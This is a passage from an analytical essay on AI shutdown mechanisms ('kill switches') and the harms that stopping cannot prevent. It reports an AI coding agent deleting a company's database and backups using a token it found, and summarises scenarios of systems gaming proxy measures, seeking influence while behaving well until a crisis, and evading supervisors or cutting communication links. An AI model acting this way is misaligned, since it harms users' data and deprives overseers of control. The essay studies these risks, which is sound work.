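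That is a good argument against relying on emergency orders, but a weaker one against the duty to maintain a stop. A company that must be able to shut down a whole family of models has to know where every version is running. OpenAI did not find the last one until 29 July. The duty would help more if it also covered internal models and required companies to decide beforehand what evidence obliges staff to stop a run.

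Thierer also expects a legal minimum to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the standard and then stop trying to do better. This can happen, but the objection is stronger where companies already compete on the feature. None of the three frameworks commits its company to being able to stop a running model, so a minimum would probably raise the standard.

#### Cost and disruption

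Under the bill, a company would face fines of up to 2 million dollars a day for most violations and up to 20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal the 500 million dollars a year that the smallest covered company earns from its system.

For everyone else, the greater harm would come from the stop itself. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. That locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes, which then slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. If hospitals or power companies depended on an AI model, a sudden shutdown could likewise remove something that was keeping people safe.

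The usual response is to limit what is stopped and prepare for it better. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could start by stopping a single capability, and could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. S.B. 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez goes further, recommending that each emergency order name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire soon unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting it.

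Aviation shows that the last of these is practical. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The US regulator later listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. But airlines could put passengers on other aircraft, whereas a hospital that stops a system can switch to a backup only if it has kept one.

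Officials could also use the power for the wrong reasons or on weak evidence. The dispute in June shows this worry is realistic, but also that governments may act without a dedicated law. A statute that specified the evidence required and allowed a prompt appeal would probably constrain officials more than an unpublished order under export rules.

#### Copies outside the developer's reach

A developer can shut down only the copies it controls. If it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if somebody steals them, other people can run the model on their own machines. S.B. 1047 would have applied only to versions under the developer's control, and the Kill Switch Act applies to systems that the company operates. Even an order to delete a model is hard to enforce. When the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete its face-recognition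 models in 2021, the agency relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had done so.

This objection shows that a kill switch couldn't stop every dangerous system. The switch could still be useful, since the agents in July were running on OpenAI's own computers, as were all the versions it later shut down. To stop copies elsewhere, people would have to act through whoever supplies the computing power. Perez proposes a public emergency power over cloud providers and similar firms, but found none in the laws he examined. Without that power, stopping these copies depends on voluntary cooperation. When companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008, one participant said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

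Some researchers want to build the control into the chips, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. A system would therefore stop by default. Railways once used a similar rule. A driver who ran over a warning detonator had to stop and treat the lack of any further signal as a sign of danger. Requiring renewal would protect people when nobody knew enough to order a stop, but a missed renewal could shut down a system that was working well. Whoever renewed the authorisation would still need evidence about what the chips were doing, and the mechanism would not affect chips already sold without it.

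## Harms that stopping cannot prevent

Suppose engineers and lawmakers solved every problem described so far. One button halts every copy of a system at once, the machine never resists, and somebody with the authority to press the button is always on duty. Some serious harms would still happen, although the button should remove most of the danger if it comes from a machine that nobody can stop. The people who put interruption first have better answers to some of these remaining harms than to others.

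### An irrevocable first act

On 24 April 2026, the AI programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

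Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* describes a routine task in which an agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains, and its founder, Jer Crane, did not know that the token could also delete data. Railway, which hosted the volume, did not ask for confirmation, and it stored the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The agent was automatic and goal-directed, but its goal was bounded. It might well have stopped if someone had told it to, but nobody had time to do so before the data was gone.

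Defenders of interruption can reply that people should require approval before a machine acts or make its actions reversible. Either measure would have helped PocketOS. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, wrote that a three-month-old backup survived but that the data since then was permanently lost. Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered, so Jacobs may have written before the recovery. In either case, the ability to restore data limited the harm.

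The AI researcher Paul Christiano has tried to define when people can safely rely on correcting a system afterwards. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can lose, *k* the number of decisions that pass before people can retrain the system on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, to roughly

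ρ × *k* × √*T*

Suppose a bad decision loses at most £10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Leaving aside constant factors, the total loss over 10,000 decisions is about £100,000, or £10 per decision. Over a million decisions it is about £1 million, or £1 per decision, so early mistakes matter less the longer the system runs. But if a single decision can destroy the company, ρ is the value of the whole company, and the bound does not rule out losing it. Christiano has not proved that neural networks achieve this bound, though he thinks it is reasonable to expect something similar.

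The reply therefore works well where people can identify irreversible actions in advance. Crane could not do this because he did not know what the token allowed. Approval steps, narrow permissions and separate backups all require some of the foresight that a stop button was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Decline without an alarm

In *What failure looks like*, from 2019, Christiano describes a decline in which no machine does anything that would make people reach for the button. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and the ones people care about. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It cannot show whether voting for her would help to create the society Bob wants, because no quick result reveals the answer. Machine learning lets organisations try a huge number of strategies, so it improves the first kind of work much faster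 than the second. Christiano expects the following sequence:

1. Organisations give machines measurable substitutes for their real aims, such as profit for service to customers, or fewer complaints for better policing.
2. As the machines improve, they find ways to raise the measure without serving the aim.
3. For a while, people notice this, choose better measures and forbid the worst methods.
4. The whole arrangement becomes too complicated for people to repair, so they use machines for the repairs too, and judge these by measurable results.
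5. Attempts at large-scale reform then meet opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

An invented example shows why an alarm may stay silent. Suppose a city has 2,000 crimes a year and residents report half of them. A system that has to reduce reported crime makes reporting tedious, and the share falls to 30 per cent while crime rises by a tenth:

before: 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 reported crimes

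after: 2,200 × 0.3 = 660 reported crimes

A rule that halted the system whenever reported crime rose would never take effect.

All three conditions of the original claim can hold here, and the stop works, but nobody has a clear reason to use it. Wiener's factory owner could tell that something was wrong because he went bankrupt. Christiano expects people to grow richer for a while, and the appearance of prosperity is one of the things the machines are optimising. Each change may also be too small to justify a stop. If each of 1,000 changes removes 0.1 per cent of people's remaining influence over their society, people keep 0.999^1000 ≈ 37 per cent of it.

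A stop can still help if people don't wait for an alarm. The city could switch the system off in a few districts for several months and ask residents everywhere whether they had been victims of crime. That would probably expose the trick, and the pause would give officials time to choose a better measure. But this test requires a measure that the system cannot influence, and Christiano is concerned with a later stage, when people need machines even to judge the results.

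He also points out that people who supervise well and catch every small failure early may never see the medium-sized failure that might have persuaded them to guard against a large one. This matters most in his second scenario, where some systems seek influence, behave well while that is useful, and stop behaving well in a crisis from which people could not recover. A record of successfully stopping small failures might then make people less cautious than they should be.

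### A process that no single machine runs

Two years later, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described harms that removing any one machine would do little to prevent. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he compares the process behind them to a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It also doesn't matter much who walks in front.

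In Critch's main story, the "Production Web", companies buy software that manages their staff, and those that automate less fall behind. Largely automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade with one another until they need nothing from outside. It is hard to prove in court that these companies do harm, because they sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow what they do. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that keep up with the automated companies. Both retellings end the same way because competition to produce more still drives events.

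A perfect stop button for one company would do little to prevent this harm. If ten equal companies share a market and a government halts one, the other nine can replace its output by growing about 11 per cent each. The process has no natural end, even though no single agent directs it and each company could be working towards a limited target.

Critch's "Flash War" also includes a case without automatic action. Two countries threaten each other with total retaliation and build systems to detect an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people monitor the systems and have orders to retaliate if the systems report an attack. In both versions, a false report starts a catastrophic war. A real officer might hesitate where a machine would not, but requiring a person's approval gives little protection if that person has already accepted the rule that leads to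 disaster.

The world's companies and governments have no common authority, so they would need an agreement before they could all stop at once. Circuit breakers in share markets can stop all traders together because the exchanges answer to the same regulators, and no trader loses business to a rival by stopping. In one version of Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure and designing more cooperative ways for systems to deal with each other, as well as making each system care about people.

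However, the story has a weak step. Software that served a company's owners should warn them that they were about to run out of water, and the governments of a few large countries could probably force a slowdown. The story is more plausible if each board has told its software to act without consulting it, because rival boards have done the same, and the software gradually drifts away from what the owners want. But then part of the problem is that individual machines are failing their owners, and competition explains why the owners tolerate this.

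### Dependence

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion new employees. He thought that by then people would have no other options, and that the system could also prevent them from reversing the change. A perfect stop button would keep the system from blocking a reversal, but people would still have no other options. In one of Critch's scenarios, governments want to shut down the automated companies but could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

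Stopping a machine can do more harm once people depend on it. Suppose a system that distributes food does 5 units of harm a year, and switching it off would do only 2 in total because staff remember the old methods. People should switch it off. Ten years later the system does 20 units of harm a year, but those staff have gone and switching it off would do 100. Switching it off would still prevent more harm than it caused after about five years, but the officials who did it would face all 100 units at once and might be out of office before anyone saw the benefit. A system can become this hard to stop without resisting, even if its goal is quite limited.

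*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how whole societies could reach this point without any machine seeking power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. If machines do the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which puts pressure on the institutions that might resist the change. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, so people can lose the ability to do the work before machines are ready to do it.

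This is a forecast, and it differs greatly from past experience. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of US output that goes to labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, through many waves of automation. They argue that AI is different because it may compete with people in nearly all mental work, leaving displaced workers unable to move into more complex jobs.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that their account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out opposition and conflict. People respond to what they believe is happening, as when frightened depositors bring down a sound bank. They might therefore turn against AI well before any measure showed serious harm. This makes a quiet slide into dependence less likely, but it doesn't show that people would stop the right systems or could still manage without them.

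Those who put interruption first would say that people should stop machines early and preserve a way to work without them. A hospital could work without its AI system for one day a month. PocketOS managed partly because other services still held traces of its bookings. Jacobs reports that Crane helped customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails, while the customers did emergency work by hand. But practising without the system is expensive, and competitors can save money by skipping it. Stopping is also easiest early on, when the case for it is weakest because people would be giving up visible benefits to avoid a harm that is still uncertain.

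### The wrong person at the button

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a policy commentary, argues that an obedient AI may be more dangerous than a rebellious one. It contrasts the film computer HAL, which kills its crew to complete its mission, with Skynet, which attacks people to preserve itself. Its real-world examples of harmful obedience include trading programs that set off the Flash Crash and YouTube recommendations that increased viewing by promoting controversy and misinformation.

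"Obedience" here means carrying out a badly stated goal to the letter. This is Wiener's problem again, and a stop is useful because the owner doesn't want the result. Brookings replies that future agents could learn to avoid triggering safeguards such as market circuit breakers. That is possible, but an agent that evades its supervisors is no longer a good example of obedience. The simulated drones Brookings also cites are a poor example for the same reason, since they may cut their communication links if these interfere with the mission.

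The argument is stronger when the person in charge wants the harm, a case the commentary barely discusses. Suppose a ruler orders a system to identify his critics so that the police can arrest them. The system does what he means and would stop if he told it to, but he never does. None of the three original conditions has to hold, because the list of critics may be short, the ruler may approve every arrest, and the program may be too simple to work around obstacles. The ability to correct the system makes things worse, because if it ever refused an order, he could have it retrained.

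*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which also follows malicious instructions. It describes as unsolved the problem of building an agent that accepts legitimate correction but still has ethical limits against misuse. A digital signature can prove who sent an order, but not that the sender should have the power to give it.

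One remedy is to let more people stop a system than can give it orders. Suppose five people can each halt it, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that all five are corrupt is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Adding people also causes more needless stops. If each of the five halts the system by mistake on 1 per cent of days, it stops on about 5 per cent of days. The arrangement could work well against a dishonest manager, but it offers much less protection against a ruler who appoints all five, because their chances of being corrupt are then far from independent.

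### The right purpose instead of a stop

A machine with good goals would avoid many of these harms. It would check before deleting a database, point out that fewer reports don't mean fewer crimes, and refuse to help arrest the ruler's critics. Some researchers therefore think it is more important to give machines good goals than to make them follow people's wishes.

*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that developers should not align AI with the sum of people's preferences, because even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes instead a fixed goal of competence, limited by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Systems could adapt to local values only within those limits. People might still be able to correct such a system, since a lawful machine would presumably obey a lawful order to stop. But a ruler with bad aims may also be able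 to change the law.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that attempts to write people's values into a machine are unreliable, because those values are often unspoken, depend on context and change over time. The machine's only goal should be to help a designated person guide and correct it. Nayebi supports his own short list of safety values by citing his earlier result that alignment becomes intractable when there are too many objectives. A single goal avoids that difficulty, but it makes the outcome depend almost entirely on the designated person's character and judgement.

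The value of correcting a machine depends partly on how good the machine already is. Clark describes work by Milli and colleagues in which a machine that acts on an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can serve him better than one that follows his literal orders. In an invented example, an overseer catches 90 per cent of a machine's mistakes but also blocks 2 per cent of its good decisions.

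| Share of decisions that are mistakes | Mistakes prevented per 1,000 decisions | Good decisions blocked per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 20 |

If a mistake and a needless block do equal harm, correction helps with the first machine but does more harm than good with the second. If a mistake does 100 times as much harm as a needless block, correction is worthwhile for both. People who expect a reliable machine and ordinary mistakes may reasonably see oversight as a burden, while those who fear a rare disaster will want to keep it.

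The critics' best argument is that nobody knows the machine's error rate beforehand. People have to examine its decisions to measure the rate, and they have to be able to change the machine to benefit from what they find. A machine whose purpose only resembles the right one may pass every test until circumstances change. Wiener asked for certainty about the purpose only where nobody could interrupt the machine. If people gave up the ability to correct machines, they would need that certainty in every case.

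*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) argues that obedience is an inadequate goal, partly because people who trust a system too much may hand over their judgement to it. But it still calls for people to be able to correct the system, contest its decisions and reverse them.

People who favor giving the machine the right purpose could make respect for human corrections part of that purpose. The two sides would then disagree mainly about what the machine should do when its understanding of the purpose conflicts with a person's instruction. If its understanding were correct, it could do better by overruling a mistaken person. But a machine with a slightly wrong purpose would have the same reason to overrule a person who was right, and that person might be unable to tell which kind of machine he was dealing with.
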